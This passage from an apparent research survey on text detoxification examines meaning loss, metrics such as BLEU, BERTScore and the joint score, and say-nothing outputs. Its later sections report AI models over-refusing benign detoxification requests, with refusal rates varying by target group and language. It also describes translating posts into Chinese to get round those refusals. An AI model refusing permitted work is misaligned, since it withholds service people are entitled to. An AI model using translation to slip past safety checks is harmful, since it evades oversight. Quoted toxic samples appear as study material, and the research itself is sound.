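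The test also omits cases where a faithful civil version exists but the system fails to produce it, which is where a warning would help most. One user wrote that they had lost access to their account "cause I told some libtard politician to kill herself". DetoxLLM changed the reason to "I expressed some strong opinions towards a politician". This hides what the user did, which they could have admitted in civil words.

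Some of ChatGPT's labels are also doubtful. It correctly labeled wishing someone a fatal illness as different in meaning from hoping they recover. But it also labeled a plain statement that an Indian minister had replied in parliament as a paraphrase of a tirade calling his reply "worthless and insincere". A detector trained on such labels may treat text as having the same meaning after its political criticism is deleted.

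Khondaker and colleagues also had four English speakers rate outputs for 200 texts. They rated the output for a non-detoxifiable text as good if it was non-toxic, fluent and based on the input, even if the meaning had changed, and rated a refusal as bad. DetoxLLM produced 55% less toxic output on these texts than the ParaDetox model. This shows that its replacements are more civil, but only the warning protects against misrepresenting the writer. Someone drafting a post can read the warning and reject the rewrite, but people who see only the published version also need the warning and may be unable to see the original.

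### When a slur becomes "people"

Logacheva, Dementieva and Moskovskiy made ruDetox, a Russian benchmark similar to ParaDetox, and introduced it with examples of "ideal detoxification". In one, the original means roughly "It's because of [slur for gay men] like these that we suffer." The ideal version removes the slur but keeps the blame: "It's because of people like these that we suffer."

In one sense this removes hate, since a gay man who reads the sentence by itself won't see an attack on gay men. The slur is also a common general insult in Russian. If the writer used it that way, for instance about corrupt officials, replacing it with "people" removes only abuse, and the rewrite is good.

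But if the writer did mean gay men, the rewrite hides the target. Readers who have followed the conversation can still work out who "people like these" are, while a moderator who sees only this comment will read it as an ordinary complaint. Replacing the slur with a neutral term would give "It's because of gay men like these that we suffer", which is still plainly hateful. On this reading the sentence is non-detoxifiable, because a rewriter must either keep the target and the hate or drop the target and change the claim. We can't tell from a single sentence which reading is right, so calling the rewrite ideal assumes that the target wasn't part of the meaning.

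The rewrite may also make hate more presentable. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach with 80 people acting as moderators for a fictional Korean news site. Each judged 100 comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the comments as written. For the others, the system hid the target, softened the offensive phrase, or did both and let people click to see the original. In one comment, which blamed women for Korea's "downfall", the softened phrase was "embarrassing moment".

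People who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful than the control group did, but they were about as good at deciding which to delete, with accuracy between 75% and 80% in every group. Their mood and tiredness were no better. Ordinary readers could miss more of the hate in a rewritten post because, unlike these participants, they usually aren't looking for it and might not know that the text was altered.

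### Rewriting, toning down or leaving the text alone

Hate speech normalisation is less ambitious than detoxification: it makes a hateful post milder without trying to remove all the hate. Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization*, argue that expecting hateful users to become completely civil demands a large change and may backfire. Banning them can also drive them to sites with fewer rules. Suggesting a milder version before they post could be a "stepping stone".

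Their system scores a post's hatefulness from 1 to 10, finds the phrases that convey the hate, and rewrites them. In training, the rewriter receives a reward of τ − φ, where φ is the new version's score and τ is the highest acceptable score, which they set at 5. In their hand-made training pairs, a post saying that an immigrant "should be hung or shot" (scored 8) becomes "This immigrant should be punished" (scored 4).

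Unlike the Russian rewrite, this one still shows whom the writer is attacking, but it changes the demand from killing to punishment. The scale also depends heavily on how explicit the hate is. Calls for violence score 8 to 10, slurs and claims of racial or gender superiority 6 or 7, and implicit hate or dark humour 1 to 3. The annotators gave "firefighter is a job for white people" only a 2. A rewriter can therefore earn its reward by making a demand for exclusion implicit. One reference rewrite drops the insults from a post and keeps "No native should be allowed to speak to any European."

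Masud and colleagues accept that a normalised post can still be hateful, but argue that fewer people will engage with it. To test this, they trained a model on Reddit data to predict how many comments a post would receive from its wording, and it predicted significantly fewer for the milder versions. Nobody posted the two versions to compare them. Even if the prediction is right, comment counts don't show whether politely worded prejudice persuades readers whom a slur would put off. Masud and colleagues share their pairs of original and normalised posts only with researchers who ask, because others might use normalised hate without platforms' knowledge.

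It is also unclear how well the method keeps the rest of a post. Human raters scored its adequacy, which mostly means keeping the intended meaning, at 4.16 out of 5 on Masud and colleagues' own data, but at 1.92, 2.6 and 2.71 on posts from Reddit, Facebook and Gab.

The case against rewriting a text is strongest when the abuse is the whole message. A civil replacement would attribute to the writer something they didn't say, and readers would lose evidence of what the writer thinks. A platform can still delete the post or put a warning in front of it without changing the writer's words. People then either see the abuse or lose the whole post, which matters little for a bare insult but a lot for a post that mixes abuse with a real complaint.

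Some angry posts seem non-detoxifiable only because people confuse being non-toxic with being nice. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) treats anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction as part of what a user means, and pairs 1,556 toxic sentences with rewrites that keep the emotional tone, so a complaint can stay angry without being abusive. This is difficult for current systems, and even the strongest models in that study tended to produce rewrites that were too polite.

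Systems can also remove too little. Dang and D'Elia read 150 of their system's rewrites in each of 15 languages and report that models often either remove harmless political criticism or leave implicit hostility in place. In an Italian example, the system removed the obscenities from a rant, but the rewrite still called readers "losers" and "idiots".

### Local edits compared with free rewrites

Editing only the toxic words risks leaving hostility behind, while rewriting the whole sentence risks changing its message. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Kyungwon Park, July 2026) compared the two approaches by having Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, rewrite 60 English texts both ways. For free rewriting, Park prompted the model to write a respectful version that kept the meaning as far as possible. For local editing, Park listed the harmful words in the prompt and told the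 model to change only those. Half the texts were Park's own selection, and half came from HateXplain, a dataset in which people have marked the words that make a post hateful or offensive.

Thirty-one annotators compared all 60 pairs without knowing which method had produced which version, making 1,860 judgments. They chose the version they considered more appropriate as a detoxified text, or said there was no clear difference. Free rewriting won on 39 texts and local editing on 15, with no winner on the other six.

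The overall result combines very different results for strong and mild toxicity. On the 30 strong texts, local editing won 14 and free rewriting 13. On the 30 mild ones, local editing won one and free rewriting 26. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.0001), but its cause is uncertain. Park treated HateXplain's hate speech as strong and its offensive language as mild, and assigned the other texts without independent checks, so the groups may differ in ways other than severity.

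The annotators' reasons fit the two risks. When they preferred a local edit, they said in 42% of judgments that the free version made unnecessary changes and in 27% that the local edit preserved meaning better. When they preferred a free rewrite, they said in 36% of judgments that the local edit left too much harm and in 29% that the free version reduced toxicity more effectively.

A local edit can be inadequate for a message like "You're a fucking waste of space". The local edit produced "You're a waste of space", while free rewriting produced "You don't seem to be contributing much right now". Annotators preferred the free rewrite by 25 to 4. The insult is close to non-detoxifiable, and the version they chose replaced it with a mild criticism. The annotators couldn't choose to leave the text alone, and nobody asked the writers, so this result doesn't show that replacing an insult is better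 than deleting it.

For "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake," annotators instead preferred the local edit, by 23 to 8, since it still contained an accusation. It described the person as "not being entirely honest" and added that some might doubt their authenticity. The free rewrite replaced the accusation with "there might be a misunderstanding" and an offer to clear it up.

Some of the failures may reflect a weak model rather than a bad method. Asked to edit "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak", Qwen replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful" and turned the criticism into praise. A stronger model would probably have found a better word, but Park's annotators judged only this model's outputs, with one version per method. Only the local prompt listed the harmful words and restricted the edits, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. People had also marked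 the harmful words in advance, whereas a deployed system would have to find them itself and would sometimes get them wrong.

Park also scored the 30 HateXplain pairs automatically, using

Q = λ·ΔT + (1 − λ)·S,

where ΔT is the drop in toxicity, S is the similarity to the original and λ is the weight on toxicity. Local editing won 86.7% of the pairs when only similarity counted, 43.3% at λ = 0.4 and 23.3% when only toxicity counted. Local edits naturally stay closer to the source and free rewrites remove more toxicity, so whoever chooses the weight largely chooses the winner. With λ at 0.6, free rewriting won most of the time for all five models that Park tried on a larger set of 300 texts. None of the five showed a gap between hate speech and offensive language anywhere near as large as the human one.

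Two language models that judged the original 60 pairs missed the difference too. GPT-4o preferred the free rewrite on 42 texts and GPT-4o-mini on 46, so both agreed with people about the overall winner. But they chose local edits about as often for mild texts as for strong ones. Where both the annotators and the model had a clear preference, they agreed on roughly two thirds of the texts. Because people and models both usually picked the free rewrite, they would often agree by chance, and after correction for this, agreement was close to zero (Cohen's κ of 0.07 and −0.12). Park recommends reporting leftover harm and unnecessary changes separately alongside any overall score, because a single number can't show which of the two a rewriter got wrong.

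## How meaning preservation is measured

Park's advice to report unnecessary changes separately helps only if researchers can detect them. Most measures of meaning preservation are similarity metrics, which score how closely a rewrite matches the toxic source, a civil version written by a person (a reference), or both. These metrics differ in what they count as a match, so they miss different losses of meaning. The evidence about them comes from rewriting tasks, including related ones such as changing a text's formality or sentiment.

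The tenant's post makes a convenient test: "My landlord is a lying bastard, he kept my whole fucking deposit." Here are three possible rewrites:

- **Faithful:** "My landlord lied to me and kept my whole deposit."
- **Over-softened:** "I was a little disappointed about my deposit."
- **Content error:** "My roommate is a liar, he kept my whole deposit."

The faithful version keeps both accusations, the over-softened one drops them, and the last one accuses the wrong person. A good measure should rank the faithful version highest.

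### Counting shared words

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of a rewrite's words and short phrases also occur in the comparison text, and penalises rewrites that are too short. chrF counts matching short runs of characters instead, so it gives partial credit for a different form of the same word. That helps in languages such as Russian, where words take many forms.

Eight of the ten words in the roommate version also occur in the source, compared with six of ten in the faithful version and three of eight in the over-softened one. The roommate version scores highest on single-word overlap even though it accuses the wrong person, because the measure doesn't distinguish important words from minor ones.

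BLEU also doesn't count synonyms as matches. For *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020) had more than 300 English speakers rate 14,000 sentence pairs for similarity in meaning. In one collection of ordinary paraphrases, the average human rating was 3.6 out of 5, but the BLEU score was 0.01 out of 1. Restaurant reviews rewritten to express the opposite opinion had a lower human rating, 2.68, but a higher BLEU score, 0.22.

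### Comparing numerical representations

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model that has learned to give similar texts similar numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Detoxification researchers mostly use LaBSE, an embedding model that covers many languages. Embeddings can recognise that "bad" and "shit" mean similar things in a complaint about an economy. But a single list of numbers for a whole sentence blurs its details, and replacing "landlord" with "roommate" may change it only slightly.

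Cosine scores also need a baseline. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) scored unrelated sentences with an early embedding metric. Randomly paired positive and negative reviews averaged 0.863, while random pairs of research paper titles and news headlines averaged 0.609. A score of 0.86 could therefore indicate a good match between a title and a headline but be no better than chance for two reviews.

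BERTScore compares texts word by word, using a vector for each word that depends on its context. *TextEconomizer* (2026), a paper on text compression, sets out the calculation. For a single pair of texts, it is

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the xᵢ are the word vectors of the source, the yⱼ are those of the rewrite, and |x| and |y| are the numbers of words. Recall (R) finds the closest match in the rewrite for each source word, so it should fall when something is missing. Precision (P) finds the closest match in the source for each word of the rewrite, so it should fall when something is new. F1 combines the two. However, "roommate" is a fairly close match for "landlord", and a negated or reversed statement can contain nearly all the same words.

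In Yamshchikov and colleagues' data, real paraphrases and rewrites averaged between 0.89 and 0.93 on BERTScore, while randomly paired sentences averaged between 0.82 and 0.85. The reviews with reversed opinions averaged 0.92, as high as most of the true paraphrases, although people rated them the least alike of all the related pairs. Even a refusal to rewrite can score 84 out of 100. The range of scores depends on the underlying model, so a BERTScore needs a baseline from unrelated pairs too.

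Learned metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT builds on BERT and gives a single score for a pair of texts. XCOMET comes from machine translation and takes the source, the rewrite and a reference together as input. Such models can learn that some word changes matter more than others. But they learn what raters of other tasks cared about, and a low score doesn't show whether a rewrite lost a fact, a feeling or just an insult.

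### Checking facts and implications

QuestEval generates questions about the texts and checks whether the source and the rewrite give the same answers. If a rewrite changes who kept a deposit, for example, the question "Who kept the deposit?" would reveal the error. But questions that cover only facts won't detect that an angry complaint has become a calm one.

A simpler check is whether names and other key details survive. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023) uses this check for formality transfer, because a polite request to a booking system is useless if it loses the destination. The check would detect the missing landlord, but it could miss a rewrite that keeps every name and reverses who did what to whom.

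Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another, and they can be run in both directions. If the rewrite doesn't follow from the source, it has added or changed something, and if the source doesn't follow from the rewrite, something is missing. The over-softened version fails the second test, because being disappointed about a deposit doesn't imply that anybody kept it. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* uses a metric of this kind, the Mutual Implication Score, whose correlation with human ratings on formality data was between 0.62 and 0.77, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Detoxification is harder to score this way, because a strict model could also penalize the faithful version, which doesn't imply that the landlord is a bastard.

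Entailment and cosine similarity can disagree sharply. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system for a related task, making text less emotionally stimulating. Its moderate and strongest settings preserved meaning about equally well by average cosine similarity (0.846 and 0.827). But 95.1% of rewrites passed the entailment test at the moderate setting, compared with 27.8% at the strongest. Few of the rewrites that failed contradicted the source. The paper attributes most of the difference to supplementary text that the strongest setting adds, and concludes that both settings preserve meaning well. That conclusion is too generous if preserving meaning includes not attributing to writers things they didn't say.

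### Asking language models and people

A language model can judge a rewrite directly, using a prompt that specifies the intended change. Pauli and colleagues' prompt gives the rewriter's target style and states that content unrelated to that style should ideally be preserved. The model then rates meaning and style separately from 1 to 5. With these instructions, it can accept the removal of "bastard" and still penalize the change involving the roommate. However, the ratings depend on the choice of model and prompt, and the model can only guess what the writer most wanted to say.

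Pauli and colleagues also propose a cheaper method that uses a small language model without asking it for a verdict. The model estimates how likely each word of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The content score is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(pᵢˢ, pᵢᵖ, pᵢʳ),

where n is the number of words or word pieces in the rewrite, and pᵢˢ, pᵢᵖ and pᵢʳ are the probabilities of the i-th one under the style, paraphrase and repeat instructions. A word lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three. "Lied" is a reasonable paraphrase of "lying", but none of the instructions gives the model much reason to write "roommate".

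Researchers test all these measures against human ratings, but the ratings depend on the instructions raters receive too. In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers judge whether Russian rewrites matched the source. The instructions are strict about ordinary omissions, so "I want to eat" doesn't match "I want to eat and sleep". But they allow changes that detoxification makes unavoidable, such as replacing "idiot" with "person". A rater who follows them could accept the Russian rewrite that referred to its target only as "people", and so could a metric that agreed perfectly with the raters.

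Many studies give raters less guidance. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a review of 97 style-transfer studies by Briakou and colleagues, who found that researchers under-specified their human evaluations and followed no common standard. Raters may also miss the loss of a dialect they don't know, so some researchers count how many dialect markers disappear.

### The joint score

The joint score (J) combines meaning preservation with the other two goals of detoxification:

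J = (1/n) Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × FL(yᵢ),

where n is the number of sentences, xᵢ is a source and yᵢ its rewrite. STA, short for style transfer accuracy, is the non-toxicity score, SIM is the similarity score and FL is the fluency score, and all three run from 0 to 1. The multiplication happens separately for each sentence, before the averaging. This matters because a system could otherwise be civil on some sentences and faithful on others and still get a good score.

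The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Rewrite of the tenant's post | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Over-softened | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Content error | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The roommate version scores highest because it stays closest to the source's wording. If these three products came from one system's rewrites of three different sentences, the system's J would be their mean, 0.69, which wouldn't show that only one of the rewrites was acceptable.

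The components of J have changed over time. In the Russian study, Logacheva and colleagues used the LaBSE cosine similarity between source and rewrite for SIM and a classifier that detects garbled sentences for FL. The 2024 multilingual competition used chrF similarity to a human reference as a stand-in for fluency. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) later found in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* that chrF had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in five of nine languages, including English. In effect, the 2024 score measured similarity twice, to the source and to a reference, and hardly measured fluency in those five languages.

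Dang and D'Elia give the formula for the 2025 competition, which uses XCOMET for fluency and defines similarity as

SIM = 0.4 cos(x, y) + 0.6 cos(r, y),

where r is the human reference. This can correct the ranking in the table. Suppose the reference is identical to the faithful rewrite and has a cosine of 0.85 with the roommate version. The faithful version's SIM rises to 0.92 and its product to 0.83, while the roommate version drops to 0.74. The advantage would shrink if the person who wrote the reference had chosen different words. Pauli and colleagues point out that a sentence can have many good rewrites that don't resemble one another, and on the two datasets where they could compare, scoring against a reference agreed less with human ratings than scoring against the source.

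Dang and D'Elia write that the organisers found near-perfect agreement between XCOMET and human fluency ratings. Protasov and colleagues found lower correlations, from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. Their new joint score (J) still agreed with people better than the 2024 version did in all nine languages. In four of them, including English, a version without a separate similarity score did slightly better still. Because the components differ, J scores from different years aren't comparable.

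### Why removing toxicity lowers similarity

The central objection to similarity metrics is that they penalize proper detoxification. Removing toxicity makes the rewrite less like its source, so the similarity score falls even if everything else survives. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) acknowledges that an unchanged copy gets the best possible score. Pauli and colleagues trace the objection to Mir and colleagues, who argued that such metrics cannot distinguish a change of style from a change of content.

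Multiplying by non-toxicity only partly solves this. A copy loses most of its score if the classifier labels it toxic, but among rewrites labelled non-toxic, similarity still tends to be highest for the one with the fewest changes. Crude methods can therefore score well. Alimova and colleagues found that deleting toxic words scored better on their own Tatar data than the mT0 model trained for detoxification, and they call deletion a strong baseline. Yet deletion can remove the claim along with the swear word, as it did in the complaint about Venezuela and Iraq.

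A rewrite without the tenant's anger has arguably lost some meaning. Pauli and colleagues accept that a radical change of style may count against content preservation, but argue that it should count less than an unrelated change of content. A similarity score can't apply this weighting because it drops in the same way whether the rewrite omits a swear word or an accusation.

### A test that separates style from content

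Pauli and colleagues tested the objection with 500 rewrites in which closeness to the source wording was a poor guide to faithfulness. They rewrote each source sentence twice. One rewrite kept the content but changed the style a lot and used freer wording. The other stayed closer to the original wording but swapped, dropped or invented a detail, much like the roommate version.

GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of the samples by making headlines catchier, emails politer, requests more persuasive or informal sentences more formal. Pauli and colleagues wrote the other 100 by hand, 50 for sentiment and 50 for detoxification, using toxic sentences from ParaDetox. Three people rated each sample for style change and for preservation of content unrelated to that change. They agreed fairly well about content, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.768, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected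 by chance.

The table shows how well each measure correlates with human ratings of content, both on the 50 detoxification samples and on ordinary outputs from existing systems. The figures for ordinary outputs are averages over five datasets, none of which covers detoxification.

| Measure | Ordinary system outputs | Detoxification samples |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| LaBSE cosine | 0.62 | −0.13 |
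| BERTScore | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Pauli and colleagues' likelihood method, 8B model | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Prompted Llama 3 70B | 0.64 | 0.72 |

BERTScore was the best measure on ordinary outputs, but on the detoxification samples neither its correlation with human judgments nor that of cosine similarity differed significantly from zero. BLEU tended to give higher scores to the rewrites that people considered worse. Comparing with a reference didn't help, as BLEU's correlation stayed at −0.45 and BERTScore's fell to −0.21. The prompted judge was the only measure that did well in both settings. On all 500 samples its correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the likelihood method and 0.29 for BLEURT.

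Fifty samples give only a rough estimate. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.65 for BLEURT and from 0.55 to 0.83 for the judge, so the judge's lead over BLEURT is less certain than its lead over BERTScore. The judge's size is also unclear. Pauli and colleagues call it a 70-billion-parameter model, but the model name in their appendix is that of an 8-billion-parameter version.

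The design also partly determines the result. The faithful rewrites depart further from the source's wording than the unfaithful ones do, so a metric that rewards similar wording is bound to perform poorly. This fairly tests whether a metric can separate style from content, but it doesn't measure how often real rewriters make fluent, civil errors that keep most of the source's wording.

### Why simple cosine did well in nine languages

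Protasov and colleagues got much better results from embeddings. They used human ratings of 16,600 pairs produced by 20 systems from the 2024 competition. Each system had rewritten up to 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages, and native speakers had answered yes or no to whether each rewrite kept the meaning.

Among the automatic content metrics, the plain LaBSE cosine similarity between source and rewrite agreed best with human ratings in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. Protasov and colleagues had expected better results from their combined metric, which measures similarity to both the source and a reference. They suggest that the raters may have favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original wording. They still recommend XCOMET for measuring content because it was consistent across languages and is harder to mislead with superficial changes.

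They also compared the combined embedding score with six language models acting as judges, using outputs from six of the systems. The embedding score beat every judge in the same five languages and in Ukrainian. This seems to contradict the results of Pauli and colleagues, whose judge easily beat the embeddings.

Most of the conflict between the studies comes from differences in what the metrics had to distinguish. Ordinary systems often change only a few words when they succeed, as the ParaDetox writers did, but they may produce nonsense, drop half the sentence or change the subject when they fail. In such data, a rewrite that is far from its source is probably a bad one, so cosine similarity can identify many failures without separating style from content. Pauli and colleagues suggest this explanation for the high correlations on existing datasets. They remove this shortcut in their own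 samples by making the faithful rewrites more distant from the source than the unfaithful ones.

The judges also had different instructions. Pauli and colleagues told their judge what change the rewriter intended, whereas Protasov and colleagues asked theirs whether two texts "mean the same or not", without mentioning detoxification. The Protasov judge's only guidance on which losses are acceptable was two worked examples. In one, replacing an obscene insult in a question with "so bad" preserves the meaning. In the other, calling a political party "a gang of idiots" doesn't mean the same as saying its members don't know their stuff. The nine-language study therefore doesn't show that embeddings beat a properly instructed judge.

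The best measure also depends on the language. Pauli and colleagues tested only English, which isn't one of the languages where plain cosine came first or the combined score beat the judges. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, found a similar divide between English and Hindi. On English detoxification, GPT-4's content ratings had a rank correlation of 0.31 with human ratings, compared with 0.19 for both cosine and BERTScore, 0.17 for BLEURT and 0.13 for BLEU. In Hindi, cosine reached 0.45, BLEURT 0.43 and GPT-4 0.42. The quality of the judge model matters too, as Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.11 in English and 0.16 in Hindi.

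None of the measures did very well in English, even on ordinary outputs. That may be because the outputs came from a mix of trained BART models and general language models such as GPT-3.5, which can paraphrase more freely. In the Russian study by Logacheva and colleagues, automatic metrics also correlated only weakly with human ratings. The correlation varied with the type of model, and the metrics tended to be less reliable for better systems. As rewriters make fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining differences are harder to detect with similarity measures.

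Similarity metrics are still useful for finding gross failures or for a first ranking of systems that edit in similar ways. On one of the five existing datasets, in which systems made arguments more appropriate, BLEU, cosine and BERTScore all ranked six sets of outputs almost as people did. The metrics are much less suitable for comparing a system that edits lightly with one that paraphrases freely, for deciding whether a particular rewrite is safe to publish under someone's name, or for rewarding a model during training. A strong judge is better for those purposes, provided it is given the intended change and checked against human ratings in the same language.

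### BERTScore as evidence in 2026

Some researchers still treat a high similarity score as sufficient evidence that a rewrite preserves meaning. In *Detoxifying Toxic Communication*, Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a system for making workplace messages civil. Their only measure of meaning preservation is BERTScore, which averaged 0.930, and they conclude that the model "consistently retained the intended meaning". They don't report human ratings of the rewrites.

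A BERTScore of 0.930 may not show that meaning was preserved, since reviews with reversed opinions scored 0.92 in Yamshchikov and colleagues' data, although the two studies may have used different underlying models. A system can also score high by changing too little. A classifier judged only 1,469 of this system's 2,062 outputs (71.2%) non-toxic, so some of the similarity may come from toxicity that the system left in place.

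Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues report a precision of 0.969, a recall of 0.948 and an F1 of 0.930. F1 should lie between precision and recall, so the F1 figure is probably mislabelled. If 0.930 is really the recall, F1 would be about 0.949, close to the 0.948 they report as recall.

The score can miss changes in meaning, as one of the paper's examples shows. The original message reads "If you can't meet deadlines, maybe this project is too much for you." The rewrite says that if the deadlines are challenging, "let's discuss how we might adjust the scope or provide additional support". The paper describes this as keeping the issue of missed deadlines and removing a personal attack. But the rewrite also removes the writer's doubt about whether the colleague can do the job, which may have been the point of the message, and replaces it with an offer of help the writer never made.

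The same overconfidence appears with other embedding metrics. El-Haj reports average cosines between 0.923 and 0.931 for the Arabic rewrites in AraDetox and takes them as a sign that the core meaning survived. Every rewrite passed a threshold of 0.70, but this means little unless we know what two unrelated Arabic posts would score. The averages hardly differ between varieties of Arabic, and El-Haj infers that dialect has little effect on fidelity, but the metric may be insensitive to what a change of dialect removes.

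Other 2026 papers use BERTScore more cautiously. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on reducing toxicity in text, supplements it with ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores similarity of meaning from 1 (severe distortion) to 5 (strong preservation). Park reports BERTScore for local and free rewrites but calls it a proxy that doesn't directly measure whether the rewrite preserved the writer's intent.

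## Outputs that score well by saying nothing

The easiest way to make a text non-toxic is to drop its message. A say-nothing output is a refusal, blank, generic or off-topic output that is non-toxic for exactly that reason. The tenant's post, "My landlord is a lying bastard, he kept my whole fucking deposit," could disappear in several ways:

- a blank output
- a refusal, such as "I can't help with this request"
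- a platitude, such as "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect"
- a change of topic, such as "It can take months to find a good flat"
- deletion of the key phrases, which might leave only "My landlord"

The opposite failure is to copy the source unchanged, which keeps the whole message and all the toxicity. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthDetoxM* that a copy typically gets a low non-toxicity score and a refusal gets a low similarity score. They had nine language models rewrite toxic texts in German, French, Spanish and Russian, and ranked the results by the product of the two scores to screen out both failures.

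A refusal may be the right response to a text that can't be detoxified, but it isn't a rewrite, and a benchmark that counts it as one overstates how well the system works.

Generic outputs are harder to recognise than refusals because they can look like rewrites. One sample pair in SynthDetoxM turns a Russian line meaning roughly "I'm a man and you're shit" into "I'm a man, and you're wrong". Alimova and colleagues gave language models a prompt with a similar Tatar example, in which "What a stupid person you are!" becomes "You're mistaken!" Neither original is about a mistake. "You're wrong" can politely replace almost any insult, so a reader learns little from it about what the writer meant.

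### Llama-2-Chat in 2024

The clearest case comes from the evaluation of DetoxLLM, the rewriter that warns users when it may have changed their meaning. Khondaker and colleagues compared it with several general chat models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, on toxic posts from sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Fox News. All scores below are out of 100.

| Measure | Llama-2-Chat | DetoxLLM |
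|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic outputs | 97.9 | 95.9 |
| Fluent outputs | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| BERTScore | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Cosine similarity to the source | 20.5 | 58.1 |
| BLEU | 11.4 | 59.3 |
| Joint score | 19.9 | 54.8 |

Llama-2-Chat was ahead on non-toxicity and fluency because it often refused, with replies such as "I cannot fulfill this request as it contains inappropriate language". That sentence is civil and grammatical, so it gets full marks on both measures. The two systems were less than four points apart on BERTScore but almost 38 points apart on cosine similarity. A researcher who reported only the first three rows could have concluded that the systems were about equally good.

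Khondaker and colleagues give the same explanation for two other chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna, but it fits Alpaca poorly. Alpaca's similarity was even lower, at 17.6, yet the classifier rated only 49% of its outputs non-toxic. Refusals are almost always non-toxic, so about half of Alpaca's outputs must have been something other than refusals, both toxic and unlike the source.

The results also depend on the test texts. On ParaDetox's test sentences, Llama-2-Chat's similarity was 56.8 and its joint score 52.4, presumably because it refused less often. Those sentences all have an accepted human rewrite, and many need only a swear word removed.

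### Whether newer models still refuse

Many language models refuse some requests to detoxify text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave a one-line instruction to detoxify a text and preserve its meaning to nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. On ParaDetox, refusal rates ranged from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for Gemma 3. On HateXplain, which has many more attacks on named groups, Mixtral refused 32.5% of the time. Larger or newer models didn't consistently refuse less often.

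These rates overstate how often the message disappeared, because Im and colleagues also count partial refusals, where a model rewrites the text but adds moral advice. Such an output is unsuitable for posting but may still contain everything the writer said. The study also counts every refusal as a false refusal, because it considers a request to detoxify harmless. Some of the HateXplain posts are probably non-detoxifiable, and refusing to rewrite those is at least defensible.

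Only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts contained a swear word, so swearing wasn't the main trigger. Refused texts tended to have higher toxicity scores than the datasets they came from, and refusals also varied by target. For each type of target, Im and colleagues divided its share of the refusals by its share of all the texts, so a ratio above 1 means that models refused such texts disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. The ratios don't adjust for toxicity, so attacks on nationalities may have been refused more often because they were harsher. Either way, a platform that relied on these models would lose more of what people say about nationality, religion and politics than of what they say about gender and sex.

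Refusal rates also vary by language. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese ones. Im and colleagues suggest that the models are worse at detecting toxicity in Chinese. They therefore translate English posts into Chinese, detoxify them and translate them back. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced refusals on HateXplain from 11.78% to 1.09%. It is less clear whether the new outputs are good rewrites. Their average BERTScore against the original posts was 0.35, on a scale adjusted so that unrelated texts score around 0. The accompanying toxicity figure describes the posts the system still refused, so it doesn't show whether the rewrites were civil.

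Refusal rates may depend on the prompt as much as on the model. In *Text Detoxification*, the 2025 study that trained rewriters with a reward, Llama 3.1 8B refused 278 of ParaDetox's 671 test sentences (41%), and 213 (32%) when the prompt included five worked examples. Im and colleagues tested the same Llama model and others on ParaDetox with a one-line instruction, and found no refusal rate above 20.1%. The longer prompt in *Text Detoxification* lists hatred, pornography, threats and other things to remove, which might make the model more cautious.

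Some researchers now choose models partly for their low refusal rates. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a dataset of hate speech and civil rewrites made with GPT-4o mini, which refused less than GPT-4o in early tests. It still refused some texts, and the paper compares this with ParaDetox, where people couldn't rewrite everything either. But the ParaDetox workers could say that removing the offence would change the meaning, whereas a model's refusal may only mean that the text set off its safety training.

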